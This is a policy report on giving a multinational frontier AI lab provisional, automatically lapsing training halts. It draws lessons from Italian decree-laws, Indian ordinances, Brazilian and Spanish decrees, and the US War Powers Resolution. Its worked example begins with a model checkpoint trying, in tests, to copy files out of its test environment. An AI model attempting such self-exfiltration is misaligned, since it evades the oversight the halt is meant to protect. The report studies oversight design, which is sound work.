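# Automatically lapsing emergency measures as a model for provisional AI training halts

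## What is a provisional training halt, and why give it an end date?

A provisional training halt is a stop to the training of an AI model that one participant in a shared project can order alone. It takes effect at once and ends on a fixed date unless a larger body votes to extend it. Emergency measures in other fields follow a similar pattern. Some constitutions let a government issue a decree with the force of a statute, which expires unless parliament approves it in time. The US War Powers Resolution of 1973 sets a 60-day limit on military action that a president begins without Congress, and World Trade Organization (WTO) rules let a state shield an industry with provisional tariffs for at most 200 days while it investigates. When the time runs out without approval, the measure lapses, so nobody has to repeal it.

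The setting is a frontier AI laboratory that several states own and govern together, called a joint lab in this report. No group of states runs one yet, so its rules still have to be designed, and evidence about them has to come from the legal precedents and from the pauses that AI companies imposed on themselves in 2026.

### What stopping a run involves

A frontier training run is the long computation that produces one of the most capable models of its day. The developer passes batches of data through a network of numbers, called parameters, and adjusts them slightly after each batch. *MoFa* (2025), a technical paper on modelling the performance of such runs, reports that they take weeks or months on tens of thousands of chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, found that training time for frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It also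 estimates that a run of more than about nine months makes little economic sense, because a developer who waited for better chips and methods would get as far at lower cost. If the trend continues, frontier runs will reach that length around 2027.

To stop a run, operators save a checkpoint, a complete record of the state of training: the parameters, the running values that govern the next corrections, and the seeds of the random-number generators. Training can later resume from there. Engineers do this routinely because hardware often fails; according to *GoCkpt* (2025), the 54-day run behind Meta's Llama 3 was interrupted every three hours on average. Starting again takes longer than stopping. *FFTrainer* (2025) describes how the machines first rebuild the connections between chips, which can take 1,000 seconds for 2,048 chips and more on larger clusters, and then load the saved state in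 some tens of seconds. Since the Llama 3 run still finished in 54 days, its restarts must have taken much less than three hours, so stopping and restarting a run deliberately should also take little time.

A halt is expensive because of the days between stopping and restarting training. During that time, the lab can leave its chips idle or give them other work, such as serving older models or testing the halted one for whatever caused the alarm. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) projects that a leading cluster will cost about $10.8 billion in 2027, but warns readers to treat the figure with caution. If the owners write that hardware off over four years, an idle day costs roughly $7.4 million.

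A halted run also loses value as algorithms improve. Epoch AI's central estimate is that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result threefold each year, with a plausible range of two to six. At that rate, after a three-month halt a new run could match the old one with about a quarter less computing. If a halt without an end date lasts until the old run is no longer worth resuming, it has cancelled the run without anyone voting to do so.

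### Who would own the lab, and who could stop it

Proposals for shared AI laboratories vary widely. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) distinguishes five concepts behind the phrase "CERN for AI", named after the European particle-physics laboratory, and finds no agreement on form or purpose. Abecassis and colleagues, who include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, want mid-sized powers to build frontier models together without the United States or China. They acknowledge that the idea has no direct precedent. They outline a governance structure with fast decisions and appointed leaders who have operational autonomy under member states' oversight, and they leave the voting rules to the founders.

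The nearest real case to a joint frontier lab is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a non-profit research lab that seven European states launched with the European Commission in December 2026. It is not yet a frontier lab. The French presidency's *Europe Launches EFAI* (Élysée, 2026) puts the planned public contribution at 100 million chip-hours a year, which equals about 11,400 chips running around the clock and is small compared with a frontier cluster. The lab also says it is interested in research beyond large language models. EFAI may become jointly owned, since a consortium of states is to be its shareholder, according to *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*, from the Lebanese news site Libnanews. At the launch, however, the founders still had to create both the consortium and the lab, with operations due to begin in the second quarter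 of 2027. The Libnanews article mentions no rule for how the states would vote or for stopping a training run.

A worked-out set of rules exists only in a proposal, the philosopher William MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI" plan, published as Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). MacAskill uses AGI, artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than the people who do it now. Intelsat was the US-led intergovernmental body for communications satellites. Its permanent agreements took effect in 1973, and it was privatized in 2001. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* treats its early years as a proof of concept for a multilateral technology project.

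MacAskill's plan has nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight would share 15%. The plan reserves 10% for states "in good standing", those that refrain from their own frontier training, and would sell the remaining 23% in stages. Votes are allocated by equity, though companies and individuals may buy non-voting shares. Members would also give up frontier training outside the project, so a halt inside it would stop nearly all of their frontier training.

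Most decisions would need a simple majority of votes, which the United States could supply alone with its 52% share. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least two thirds of the founders (six of nine). The United States could therefore block any major decision, but would need the agreement of at least five other founders to pass one. The draft treaty text that MacAskill appends includes the two-thirds vote but omits the founder requirement.

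MacAskill's list of major decisions includes choosing the company to do the work, limiting the values that developers build into the model, deploying a model, releasing its parameters and amending the treaty. It does not include halting a training run. Read literally, this makes a halt an ordinary decision, which Washington could order or refuse by itself.

Two other provisions of the plan come close to a provisional halt. Development would follow a responsible scaling policy, a document that ties further training to safety measures, and members could add stopping conditions to it by a two-thirds vote. The leaders of every founding state would also have access to kill switches for the data centres, half of which would be on US soil. MacAskill does not specify whether one founder could use a switch alone. He intends the switches to deter the United States from seizing the project once AGI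 exists, not to give a member three weeks to investigate a troubling test result. The lack of a provision for such a short pause is a little surprising, since he counts the ability to pause for even a few months among the main benefits of an international project. He does expect many of his specifics to be wrong, and he wrote the plan as a sketch to provoke better ones.

A joint lab that included the United States might give its partners less than this. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, considers decision by consensus, one vote per state, and votes weighted by contribution, and finds that each risks either gridlock or an outvoted US government. He thinks it more likely that the United States would decide and would notify or consult its allies, who could complain or leave but would have no explicit decision rights. Belfield also describes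 chips that start a workload only when every party has approved it cryptographically, which gives each party a veto. But that veto applies only to the start of a run, and most of what might alarm a member will turn up later.

A provisional halt would give such a member an option stronger than complaining but less drastic than leaving. If Belfield is right about American preferences, it is also about the most the smaller partners could hope to get, and its fixed end date might make it acceptable.

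### Stopping safe work and continuing dangerous work

Under any halt rule, members may stop safe work or let dangerous work continue. Making a halt harder to call reduces mistaken stops but increases the chance of missing a danger. Every rule involves this tradeoff because members have to act before they know whether the work is dangerous.

A mistaken stop wastes money and time, whereas the harm from a missed danger may be irreversible. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that where a decision is irreversible, control exists only if somebody can intervene before the point of no return. It offers the rocket launch as a model. A controller polls every station, and a single "no-go" holds the launch without the objector having to win an argument first. On this view, each member of a joint lab should be able to stop a training run on its own.

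The comparison is weaker than it looks because everyone polled before a launch wants the rocket to fly safely, while the member states of a joint lab would also have other interests and would bear very unequal shares of the cost. A 30-day halt at $7.4 million a day would cost about $222 million. Divided by MacAskill's equity shares, that is about $115 million for the United States and about $4 million for a founder with an equal eighth of the 15%. An accident could hurt that founder's citizens as badly as anyone's, so it would reasonably want to stop at a much lower probability of danger than the United States would.

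A government with the right to halt a run alone can use it out of caution, but the low cost also makes obstruction attractive. A government that wants more chips on its own territory, better licence terms, or time for a domestic company to catch up can stop the run for $4 million and offer to lift the halt in return for a concession. Its partners will often be unable to tell whether it is worried or obstructive, since it would cite the same test result either way.

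A mistaken stop can also harm safety. Rosenbacke and colleagues start from the public statements of September 2026 in which leaders of the largest AI companies said that none of them could slow down alone. A developer that pauses while others carry on may lose its place at the frontier and leave the world no safer. A joint lab that was more careful than its rivals would do some harm by falling behind them.

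An end date limits what one member can do to the others, though it doesn't help them judge whether an alarm is real. If a halt can last only a known number of days, the partners can let a member act on thin evidence, and early evidence is usually thin. The deadline also means that the objector must persuade the majority by a certain date to keep the halt in place, whereas a permanent veto would leave the majority to persuade the objector. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that stock exchanges fix in advance the price movement at which trading stops, so that nobody has to make that decision in a panic. The restart should also be fixed in advance, for much the same reason.

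However, the danger may outlast the halt. A halt might lapse because the investigators needed five weeks and had four, or because members who disliked it waited for it to expire. The lab would then resume the run with the questions about it unresolved. Governments may also be tempted to call too many halts if each one is short and causes little disruption. These objections are serious, and their strength depends on details that the phrase "end date" leaves out.

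### One halt, day by day

A lapsing measure has five parts: a trigger, a first period, a confirming vote, a default rule and limits on repetition. To see how these work, suppose a joint lab with MacAskill's nine founders is five months into a training run. Its charter lets any founder halt training for 30 days, after which the halt ends unless six of the nine vote to extend it. The numbers are only illustrative.

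On day 0, a Dutch evaluator at the lab sees the newest checkpoint try, in several tests, to copy files out of its test environment. The Netherlands sends the director a signed notice that names the run and attaches the logs. The notice triggers the halt and makes the Netherlands the triggering member. The charter has to specify who may trigger a halt and what they must show. Here, any founder may do so by giving a written reason. Operators save a checkpoint and stop the run within the hour. The director has no power to refuse, since that power would reduce the notice to a request.

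The first period begins when training stops and lasts up to 30 days, during which the halt rests on Dutch authority alone. On day 1 the lab uses a tenth of the chips to test the halted checkpoint and the rest to serve older models. The charter must allow the testing, since a ban on all use of the halted model would also stop the investigation. By day 12 the investigators have reproduced the behaviour in three of fifty attempts. The lab's engineers blame a fault in the test environment, but the Dutch evaluator does not believe them. If the engineers had proved their point, the Netherlands could have withdrawn its notice and training could have restarted that afternoon.

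The founders meet on day 26 for the confirming vote. Five want to extend the halt, two oppose it and two do not attend, so the motion fails by one vote. If the charter had copied MacAskill's rule for major decisions, an extension would also have needed two thirds of the votes weighted by equity, and therefore American consent. The other eight founders could then have kept a run stopped against American wishes only during the first period.

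The default rule determines what happens after the motion fails. Under this charter, the halt lapses at the end of day 30, and operators reload the checkpoint without waiting for an order. If a halt instead stayed in force until six founders voted to end it, the same nine governments, with the same opinions and the same two absences, would leave the run stopped indefinitely.

On day 31 Germany, which had voted for the extension, sends its own notice with the same logs attached. If the charter doesn't limit repeat halts, another 30 days begin. Nine founders taking turns could stop the run for 270 days, about as long as Epoch AI thinks any run is worth continuing, without winning a confirming vote. These temporary halts would together amount to a permanent veto. The charter could forbid a second halt on the same evidence, or any second halt on the same run for several months. The broader ban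 is easier to enforce, but it would prevent Germany from halting the run if its own evaluators found something new on day 40.

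## How do decree-laws lapse, and how have governments got round the deadline?

For nearly twenty years, Italian governments reissued temporary measures when they ran out, as Germany does on day 31 of that example. Italy's constitution has set a deadline for such measures since 1948. Italian lawyers have counted how many met it, and their figures show how an end date works when a government does not want one.

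### Sixty days under Article 77

Article 77 lets the government adopt a decree-law, a text with the force of a statute, before parliament has voted on it. The government may do this only in extraordinary cases of necessity and urgency, and it acts on its own responsibility. The decree takes effect at once. The government must present it to both chambers of parliament on the day it is adopted, and they must meet within five days, even if they have been dissolved. They have 60 days from publication to convert the decree into ordinary law, with or without amendments. The decree lapses if they reject it or do not hold a final vote in that time.

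The government cannot extend the 60-day deadline, and parliament cannot convert a decree after it passes, as Italy's Constitutional Court explained in *Sentenza 360/1996* (1996). The 60 days correspond to the first period of the Dutch halt, and conversion corresponds to the vote confirming that halt.

Under Article 77, an unconverted decree loses its effect from the beginning, as though the government had never issued it. Domenicali (2021), in *La decadenza dei decreti-legge nella prassi*, traces this rule to an October 1947 debate in the assembly that wrote the constitution. Under a 1926 law, unconverted decrees had lapsed only for the future, and the drafting committee wanted to keep that rule. Tosato, a member of the assembly, asked for retroactive lapse as a stronger deterrent. His colleague Codacci Pisanelli objected that this would have such bad practical consequences that parliament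 would always convert decrees to avoid them.

The assembly chose the harsh version but let parliament soften it by passing a separate law to settle the legal relations that arose while the decree was in force. Domenicali found that parliament almost always does so, using a stock formula that keeps everything done under the decree valid. The sanction meant to deter governments therefore seldom hurts them. It could not have worked everywhere anyway, because some of a decree's effects cannot be undone, above all in criminal law.

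If the members refuse to extend a training halt, they likewise cannot recover the days already spent idle. A charter could still adopt the power to settle the effects of a lapsed measure, for instance by letting the members decide who pays for the days the halt was in force.

The deadline also weakens checks that come late. The president must sign the conversion law and can send it back to parliament, but if this happens near the end of the 60 days, parliament may not pass it again in time and the decree lapses. Presidents sent back about ten conversion laws between 1987 and the early 2000s, mostly because parliament had added unfunded spending. Since then they have generally preferred to send warnings.

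### How reissue became routine

The figures in Domenicali, Chinni's *La decretazione d'urgenza tra abusi e controlli* (2012) and Di Costanzo's *La produzione legislativa nella XIX legislatura* (2025) together cover almost all of the republic's history.

| Period | Decree-laws issued | Not converted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1948–1972 | few | 1–5% | Domenicali |
| 1972–1976 | about double the earlier number | 12.5% | Domenicali |
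| 1979–1980 | – | about 55% | Domenicali |
| 1987–1996 | 259 in 1993, 327 in 1994, 296 in 1995 | 60–75% | Chinni; Domenicali |
| 2013–2018 | 100 | 17% | Di Costanzo |
| 2018–2022 | 146 | 28% | Di Costanzo |
| October 2022 to autumn 2025 | 108 | 11% | Di Costanzo |

For a generation decrees rarely lapsed, and only three did in the fifteen years to 1963. During the 1970s coalitions became unstable and ordinary bills moved slowly, so governments turned to decrees instead. By 1979–1980 more than half were going unconverted, usually because time ran out rather than because parliament rejected them, and the government generally suffered no political harm.

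The government avoided the consequences of a lapse by restarting the 60-day period. Shortly before a decree expired, the government adopted a new one with the same text, or with whatever changes parliament had discussed in the meantime. Chinni reports that genuinely new decrees came at a steady rate of about four a month. If that rate held in 1995, roughly 250 of that year's 296 decrees were reissues.

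Parliament still had some influence over the decrees that governments reissued. Domenicali describes how one chamber would approve an amendment, time would run out before the other had voted, and the government would write the amendment into the next version. This continued until Parliament converted the last decree in the chain into law, with a clause validating all the earlier ones. Reissue gave coalition partners and the opposition more time to bargain while the rules were already in force.

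Sometimes, however, the government gave up on conversion because it had already got what it wanted from the provisional period. This part of the Italian experience should worry the founders of a joint lab most, because a state that calls a halt only to gain time gets its 30 days whether or not it wins the confirming vote.

### The judgment of 1996

Weaker remedies had failed by then. In the early 1980s both chambers introduced a preliminary check on whether a decree was really urgent. In 1988 the Constitutional Court warned that reissuing decrees raised grave doubts, and parliament passed Law 400 that year, which forbids the government to renew a decree that either chamber has voted down. Since most decrees expired at the deadline without being voted down, the ban can rarely have applied.

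Another part of Law 400 made matters worse by stopping governments from using a new decree to validate the effects of the lapsed one. Governments responded by putting the validation into the conversion bill, which might not pass for a year or more. Until it passed, Chinni explains, citizens and officials could not be sure which rules had applied in the previous months.

The Court had trouble ruling on the practice because a constitutional case took longer than 60 days. By the time the judges heard it, the decree had lapsed and they had nothing left to strike down. In March 1996 the Court got round this by ruling that a challenge to a lapsed provision could pass to the identical provision in the decree then in force. Any panel that heard complaints about a 30-day halt would face the same difficulty, because the halt would probably be over before the panel ruled.

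The case that ended reissue began with a criminal trial in Macerata, in central Italy, over waste that the defendant had transported and stored without a permit. A decree clause that the government had adopted in January 1994 and kept renewing exempted some conduct of this sort from punishment. The trial judge first challenged the November 1995 version. The government reissued it in January, March, May, July and September 1996, before the Court ruled that October. The state's lawyers asked the Court to dismiss the case, arguing that the challenged decrees had lapsed.

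Instead, the Corte costituzionale held that Article 77 implicitly forbids reissue, for several reasons:

- A second decree postpones a deadline that the constitution treats as absolute.
- A government that cites the same emergency for two years can hardly call it extraordinary.
- Repeated reissue weakens the penalty of retroactive lapse, because people come to expect that parliament will validate the whole chain in the end.

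The Court added that nobody can plan around rules whose duration and final outcome are unknown, and that this is especially serious in criminal law.

Despite the ban, the government may issue another decree on the same subject if it differs in substance from the old one or rests on new and extraordinary grounds. Delay in converting the old decree does not count as such a ground. The Court also exempted reissued decrees that parliament had already converted, and nearly all of those whose 60 days were still running, because conversion cures the defect.

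Chinni thinks these exceptions left governments plenty of room to keep reissuing decrees, and is struck that they did not. Parliament ended the remaining chains within months, and reissue almost disappeared. The Court had support from ordinary judges, who had been referring reissued decrees to it in large numbers, and from the president, Oscar Luigi Scalfaro, who in May 1996 had called the practice a usurpation of parliament's powers. A joint lab would have no such court or head of state, so its founders could not count on a court later finding an implicit ban on reissue and would have to write an explicit one into the charter.

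### What governments did next

The number of decrees fell sharply after 1996, but demand for fast legislation remained. Governments now had to get each decree through parliament within 60 days, and did so largely by limiting what parliament could discuss.

Governments rely mainly on the confidence vote. A government that loses one must resign, so members of the majority who dislike a decree must either accept it or bring down their own government. The government usually combines the vote with a single amendment that replaces the whole text of the conversion bill, so members cannot propose changes or vote on separate parts.

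The Corte costituzionale's *Judgment No. 32 Year 2014* (2014) describes an extreme case. In December 2005 the government issued a decree of five articles, mainly about security and funding for the Turin Winter Olympics, but also about treatment programmes for repeat offenders addicted to drugs. During conversion the Senate added 25 articles. Some came from a drug bill that had been waiting in the Senate for three years, and these removed the distinction between hard and soft drugs. The prison term for an offence involving cannabis, previously two to six years, became six to twenty years. The government put the new text into a single amendment and tied it to a confidence vote.

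The Court struck down the drug provisions because they had no connection with the decree. It reasoned that the shortened parliamentary procedure for conversion laws is justified only because a temporary measure is about to expire, so ordinary legislation should not use it. The judgment came eight years after the law, and the provisions had affected prison terms in the meantime.

Governments also learned to keep a decree's rules in force by moving them into another decree's conversion law. For example, while decree A is going through parliament, the government issues decree B but never tries to convert it. Before B's 60 days are up, the majority inserts B's text into the conversion law for A, which also repeals B and validates its effects. B counts as unconverted, but its rules stay in force without a break. In parliamentary slang, such texts are called Minotaur decrees.

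Moving the content of an expiring decree into another decree's conversion law became common during the Covid-19 pandemic. By Domenicali's count, parliament failed to convert 31 of the decrees issued between 2018 and November 2021, and the content of 29 passed into other conversion laws. Only one decree lapsed outright, and the next budget law revived its content. One 2020 law absorbed four decrees on economic relief. A 2021 law absorbed two decrees on farming and employment, which were unrelated to its subject, because they would otherwise have expired during the summer recess. President Sergio Mattarella signed that law but wrote to the government and parliament that such mergers should be exceptional.

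The practice made some sense because conditions changed every few weeks, and it let the government correct a measure without waiting for parliament to finish with the previous one. But it also meant that people could no longer tell from a formal lapse whether a rule had ended.

The Corte costituzionale's *Report on the Activities of the Constitutional Court for the Year 2025* summarises three further rulings on unrelated amendments from that year. In Judgment 205, the Court repeated that a conversion law may not contain unrelated provisions, since this would deprive parliament of an ordinary debate. In Judgment 44, it required amendments to concern the same subject as the decree, but upheld additions about public funding for local television. In Judgment 90, on decrees that cover many subjects from the outset, it considered whether a provision serves the decree's dominant purpose. In all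 such cases, the Court intervenes only where the link to the original emergency is clearly broken.

This test is fairly lenient. A government that begins with a broad decree can attach more provisions to it later. The founders of a joint lab could have a similar problem if members made their votes to extend a halt conditional on chip allocations or licence terms, so it would be prudent to confine the motion to the halt.

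### What a conversion rate can show

Between October 2022 and October 2025 parliament converted about 89% of the decrees that were no longer pending. Di Costanzo notes that only 12 lapsed, compared with 41 in the previous legislature, and suggests that government and parliament have become better at planning. But when Giorgia Meloni's government reached its hundredth decree, Chiara Braga, who leads the opposition Democratic Party's deputies, said that parliament's only remaining role was to ratify decisions made elsewhere, according to LaPresse's *Parliament opposition parties with 100 decrees the government is mortifying democracy* (2025).

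The drop from 41 unconverted decrees to 12 may mean only that the government now moves fewer texts from one decree to another. Domenicali's breakdown shows that hardly any of the unconverted decrees had failed in substance. The later period was also shorter, three years against four and a half. The figure of 41 matches the official totals in the Camera dei deputati's *La produzione normativa* (2022), which records 146 decrees and 104 conversion laws for 2018–2022.

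Di Costanzo's data show that the government attached a confidence vote to 54 decrees, more than half the number that parliament converted. *Riforme, leggi e fiducie. Macro-numeri di 4 anni legislatura* (2026), by the Italian news agency AGI, counts nearly 140 decrees converted or pending by September 2026, and over 140 confidence votes, 90% of them on decrees. *Con la legge elettorale il governo Meloni è arrivato a 130 questioni* (Gonzato, 2026) counts 130 confidence votes up to 7 October. On either count, well over a hundred confidence votes were on decrees, though one decree can need a vote in each chamber.

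Parliament amended 88 of the 95 decrees that Di Costanzo's chart lists as converted (the article's text gives 98). Braga complained that amendment was often impossible. Both can be true, because the government itself writes the amended text on which it calls a confidence vote. Domenicali is more charitable and points out that these texts also include requests from members of parliament, for whom amendment is often the only chance to influence the law.

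Careful use plausibly explains the early republic's conversion rate of 95% or more. Governments issued few decrees, and until 1963 parliament converted more than half of them unchanged. Today's government issues about three a month and threatens to resign over more than half of them. In 2023 conversion laws accounted for 37 of the 83 laws passed, according to the Camera dei deputati's *Produzione legislativa nella XIX legislatura* (2026), and for 28 of 86 in 2024. A government that kept decrees for real emergencies would not need so many decrees or resignation threats, so the present conversion rate seems to reflect party discipline more than restraint.

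A low conversion rate can also mislead. In the mid-1990s parliament left up to three quarters of decrees unconverted, but governments kept their content in force by reissuing them. A joint lab that tracked only the share of halts its members extended would learn little about whether they used halts well. It would also have to record how often members called halts and whether they halted the same run again soon afterwards.

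### India, Brazil and Spain

Other constitutions provide for similar measures with different deadlines. In India the president, acting on the government's advice, may issue an ordinance while at least one house of Parliament is not in session. It ends six weeks after Parliament reassembles unless Parliament replaces it with an act. Since up to six months may pass between sittings, an ordinance can last about seven and a half months. State governors have a similar power.

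Governors of the Indian state of Bihar bypassed its legislature for years by reissuing ordinances each time a legislative session ended. Between 1967 and 1981 they issued 256 ordinances and kept some in force for as long as 14 years. D. C. Wadhwa, an economist, documented the practice and challenged it in the Supreme Court, which in 1986 called it a fraud on the constitution. The Court made an exception for cases in which a legislature had too much business to deal with an ordinance in a short session.

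Three years later Bihar began another chain of ordinances to take control of 429 Sanskrit schools, and it lasted until 1992. In *Krishna Kumar Singh v. State of Bihar* (2017) a seven-judge bench again condemned repromulgation. The majority held that a government must lay every ordinance before the legislature, and that rights created by an ordinance outlast it only if undoing them would be impracticable or would harm the public interest.

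Unlike Italy's deadline, India's six weeks run from the day the legislature meets, and the government has a large say in when that is. A charter that let a halt last "until the next meeting of the council" would have the same flaw, because whoever set the calendar would control the length of the halt.

Brazil's 1988 constitution gave the president's provisional measures 30 days and did not expressly forbid reissuing them after they lapsed, so presidents reissued them month after month. The measure that introduced Brazil's current currency, the real, in mid-1994 was reissued for a year before Congress converted it into law. A constitutional amendment of September 2001 changed the period to 60 days, with one automatic 60-day extension if Congress has not finished voting. It also bars presidents from reissuing a measure in the same annual session in which Congress rejected it or let it lapse.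 After 45 days, an undecided measure takes priority over other business in the chamber considering it, which puts pressure on members to vote.

Under the Brazilian rules, a lapsed measure loses effect from the start, as in Italy. But if Congress does not settle the consequences within 60 days, whatever people did under the measure remains valid. The amendment set no deadline for measures already in force when it passed. They stayed in force until someone revoked them or Congress took a final decision, and some were still law two decades later.

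Spain has the shortest deadline of the four. The Congress of Deputies, the lower house, must vote within 30 days on the decree as a whole, by simple majority and without amendments. The Senate takes no part. If Congress rejects the decree, it stops applying from then on. If Congress approves it, members can still ask to turn it into a bill and take longer to amend it. This procedure seems closer than Italy's to what a joint lab would need, since whether to keep a halt in place for now is also a yes-or-no question.

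Spanish governments sometimes lose these votes. In January 2025 Pedro Sánchez's minority government put a pension increase, transport subsidies and dozens of other measures into one decree, and Congress voted it down. Within a week the government had negotiated a shorter version with the Catalan party Junts and issued it as a new decree, which Congress approved in February. Since the government had to make a real concession after its defeat, it is hard to see how a ban on reissuing the decree would have benefited the public.

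### A government has a majority, and a lone member does not

Sánchez's defeat was unusual because a parliamentary government normally commands the majority that has to confirm its decree. When such a government fails to get a decree confirmed, it has usually backed down or run out of time. A member that halts training in a joint lab can't count on a majority unless it holds one itself, as the United States would under MacAskill's plan. The Netherlands needed five more votes in the nine-founder example, and it would hold less than 2% of the vote if members voted by equity.

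Conversion rates are therefore almost no use for predicting how many halts would survive a confirming vote, because they come from systems in which whoever triggers the measure is usually on the same side as the body that confirms it. The rule that a measure lapses if the confirming body doesn't act is much harsher for a lone member than for an Italian cabinet, which can set parliament's priorities and stake its own survival on the result.

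Because of the same difference, a joint lab should expect reissue rather than the other Italian workarounds. A confidence vote needs a majority that fears losing power, and moving a decree's content into another law needs a majority that will pass that law. Reissue needs only the power to start a temporary measure, which every founder in the example has.

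## Has the 60-day limit in the War Powers Resolution ended military action?

No military operation has clearly ended because it reached the 60-day limit in the War Powers Resolution. The limit also applies to a measure that the US president can start alone. Italian governments reissued their decrees because everyone accepted that the old ones lapsed at the deadline, whereas American presidents have more often denied that the deadline applied to them or that it had arrived.

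### What the 1973 law requires

Congress passed the resolution over President Richard Nixon's veto, after US aircraft had bombed Cambodia without its approval. The law applies when a president sends forces into hostilities, or into a situation where hostilities are clearly imminent, and Congress has neither declared war nor authorised the operation. It sets out a sequence:

1. The president reports to Congress within 48 hours.
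2. He ends the use of those forces within 60 days of the report, or of the date on which the report was due if that is earlier, unless Congress authorises the operation in the meantime.
3. He can take up to 30 more days if he certifies that the safety of the troops requires it while he withdraws them.

The limit applies without a vote in Congress, so on paper an operation must end if Congress does nothing. The national security lawyer Scott Anderson (2026) points out in *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days* that the limit can fall on day 62, because a president may take 48 hours to submit the report that starts the clock. The law also requires reports on lesser deployments, such as moving combat-equipped troops into a foreign country, but those reports don't start the clock. Presidents therefore tend to write that a report is "consistent with" the resolution without naming the provision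 it falls under, which lets them argue later that the 60 days never began.

### Why Congress and the courts have struggled to enforce it

The War Powers Resolution also allowed Congress to order a withdrawal at any time by concurrent resolution, which needs only simple majorities in both chambers and does not go to the president. In 1983, in the immigration case *INS v. Chadha*, the Supreme Court held that the Constitution requires Congress to present binding decisions to the president for signature or veto. The Court did not rule on the War Powers Resolution itself, but most lawyers now doubt that a concurrent resolution can bind a president.

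Congress responded by creating a fast procedure in the Senate for joint resolutions, which do go to the president. He can veto them, as Donald Trump did in 2019 when both chambers voted to end US involvement in the war in Yemen. According to *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution*, an analysis by former government lawyers in Just Security, this nearly reverses what the constitution provides. A majority of Congress is supposed to be needed to start a war, but stopping one that a president started alone now takes two thirds of each chamber.

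Courts could in principle order a president to comply. Anderson explains that judges dismissed the earlier lawsuits over the limit without deciding whether the president had broken the law. Some relied on the political question doctrine, under which courts leave certain disputes to the elected branches, and saw no reason to confront a president when Congress as a body had not done so. The Supreme Court narrowed that doctrine in *Zivotofsky v. Clinton* (2012), holding that judges must decide whether a president has violated a statute.

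Standing is now probably the greater obstacle, because a plaintiff has to show a concrete personal injury. Individual members of Congress almost certainly can't do this, though a soldier sent to the conflict probably can. But the army can reassign that soldier, which may end the case, and professional soldiers may be reluctant to risk their careers by suing. Anderson suggests that a state might also sue if its universities had to refund the tuition of students called up to serve. Even then, the president could end the operation before the judgment and leave the court with nothing to decide. Italy's Constitutional Court had much the same problem with lapsed decrees.

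### Libya, 2011

In March 2011 the United States joined a bombing campaign in Libya that NATO soon took over. President Barack Obama's administration reported the campaign to Congress as hostilities. When the 60 days ran out, US aircraft were still flying missions, and the administration told Congress it did not need approval because the operation no longer amounted to "hostilities".

The War Powers Resolution does not define "hostilities." The House committee that worked on it wrote in its report that it chose the word over "armed conflict" because it was broader. The committee wanted to cover confrontations in which nobody had fired yet but there was a clear and present danger of fighting. In 1975 the State Department's legal adviser gave Congress a narrower definition, under which hostilities exist when US units are actively exchanging fire with an enemy.

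As Just Security recounts, the Obama administration built on the narrower tradition and relied on four features of the Libyan operation taken together:

- US forces had a limited mission and mostly supported NATO allies, who were carrying out a UN Security Council resolution.
- There were no American ground troops, and Libya could do little harm to the aircraft.
- Without ground troops, the fighting was unlikely to escalate.
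- The United States used limited means, mainly strikes on air defences and drone attacks on particular targets.

The Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch on the law, disagreed, but the administration went ahead anyway. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee, led by the Democrat John Kerry, then approved a text declaring that the same activities were hostilities subject to the 60-day limit. The text did not affect the bombing, which continued until the Libyan government fell that October. Obama's officials had also considered briefly stopping all operations so that the 60-day clock would restart when they resumed, according to Liberty Nation's *Trump's US Iran War Powers Deadline Looms*.

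Later presidents could use the argument about risk to American forces. In September 2025, the Trump administration reported to Congress that it had struck boats suspected of carrying drugs. The boats and weapons had not changed by November, but the 60 days had run out, and the administration was claiming that such strikes were not hostilities because the boats' crews were too far away to endanger any American.

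### Iran, 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, in what the Pentagon called Operation Epic Fury. Trump notified Congress on 2 March, which made 1 May the 60-day deadline. On 7 April, 36 days after the notice, he ordered a two-week ceasefire, which he later extended. US forces began a blockade of Iranian ports on 13 April. On 19 April they fired on an Iranian-flagged ship to disable it, and marines then seized it.

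Opponents of the war came close to a majority before the deadline. The House of Representatives rejected a concurrent resolution by 213 to 214 on 16 April, and the Senate rejected a joint resolution by 47 to 50 on 30 April. The same day, the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, told a Senate committee that, as he understood it, the 60-day clock "pauses or stops in a ceasefire", as CBS News' *Trump tells Congress "hostilities" with Iran have "terminated"* reports.

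On 1 May, Trump wrote to congressional leaders that there had been no exchange of fire since 7 April and that the hostilities "have terminated". He did not use the 30-day extension. At a political event in Florida the same day, he said, "We're in a war."

### Can a ceasefire stop the clock?

If a ceasefire "pauses" the clock, as Hegseth said, the president still had 24 of his 60 days left when fighting resumed. The Washington Examiner's *The long unanswered question of the War Powers Act's constitutionality* drew that conclusion from Hegseth's testimony. If the hostilities have "terminated," as Trump said, any later attack begins a new conflict and the president gets another 60 days.

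The second reading had precedents under earlier presidents. During clashes with Iran in the Persian Gulf in 1987–88, Ronald Reagan's administration reported each exchange of fire as a separate event, sometimes adding that it considered the matter closed. Barack Obama's administration sent Congress nearly weekly reports on strikes against the Islamic State in August and September 2014, then claimed instead that a 2001 statute already authorised them. Joe Biden's administration did something similar from October 2023 to January 2024 for its strikes on Iran-backed militias in Iraq and Syria. Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, calls this practice of dividing hostilities into separate events "salami-slicing".

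In JURIST's *The 60-Day Clock Is Still Running*, the international lawyer David Crane argues that the text of the War Powers Resolution doesn't allow a pause. Congress allowed one extension, for the safe withdrawal of troops, and included no provision for suspending the count. A president who could suspend it could alternate short attacks with ceasefires indefinitely. Crane adds that no earlier administration had claimed that a ceasefire stops the clock. That seems right, but Reagan, Obama and Biden had reached almost the same result by counting incidents separately.

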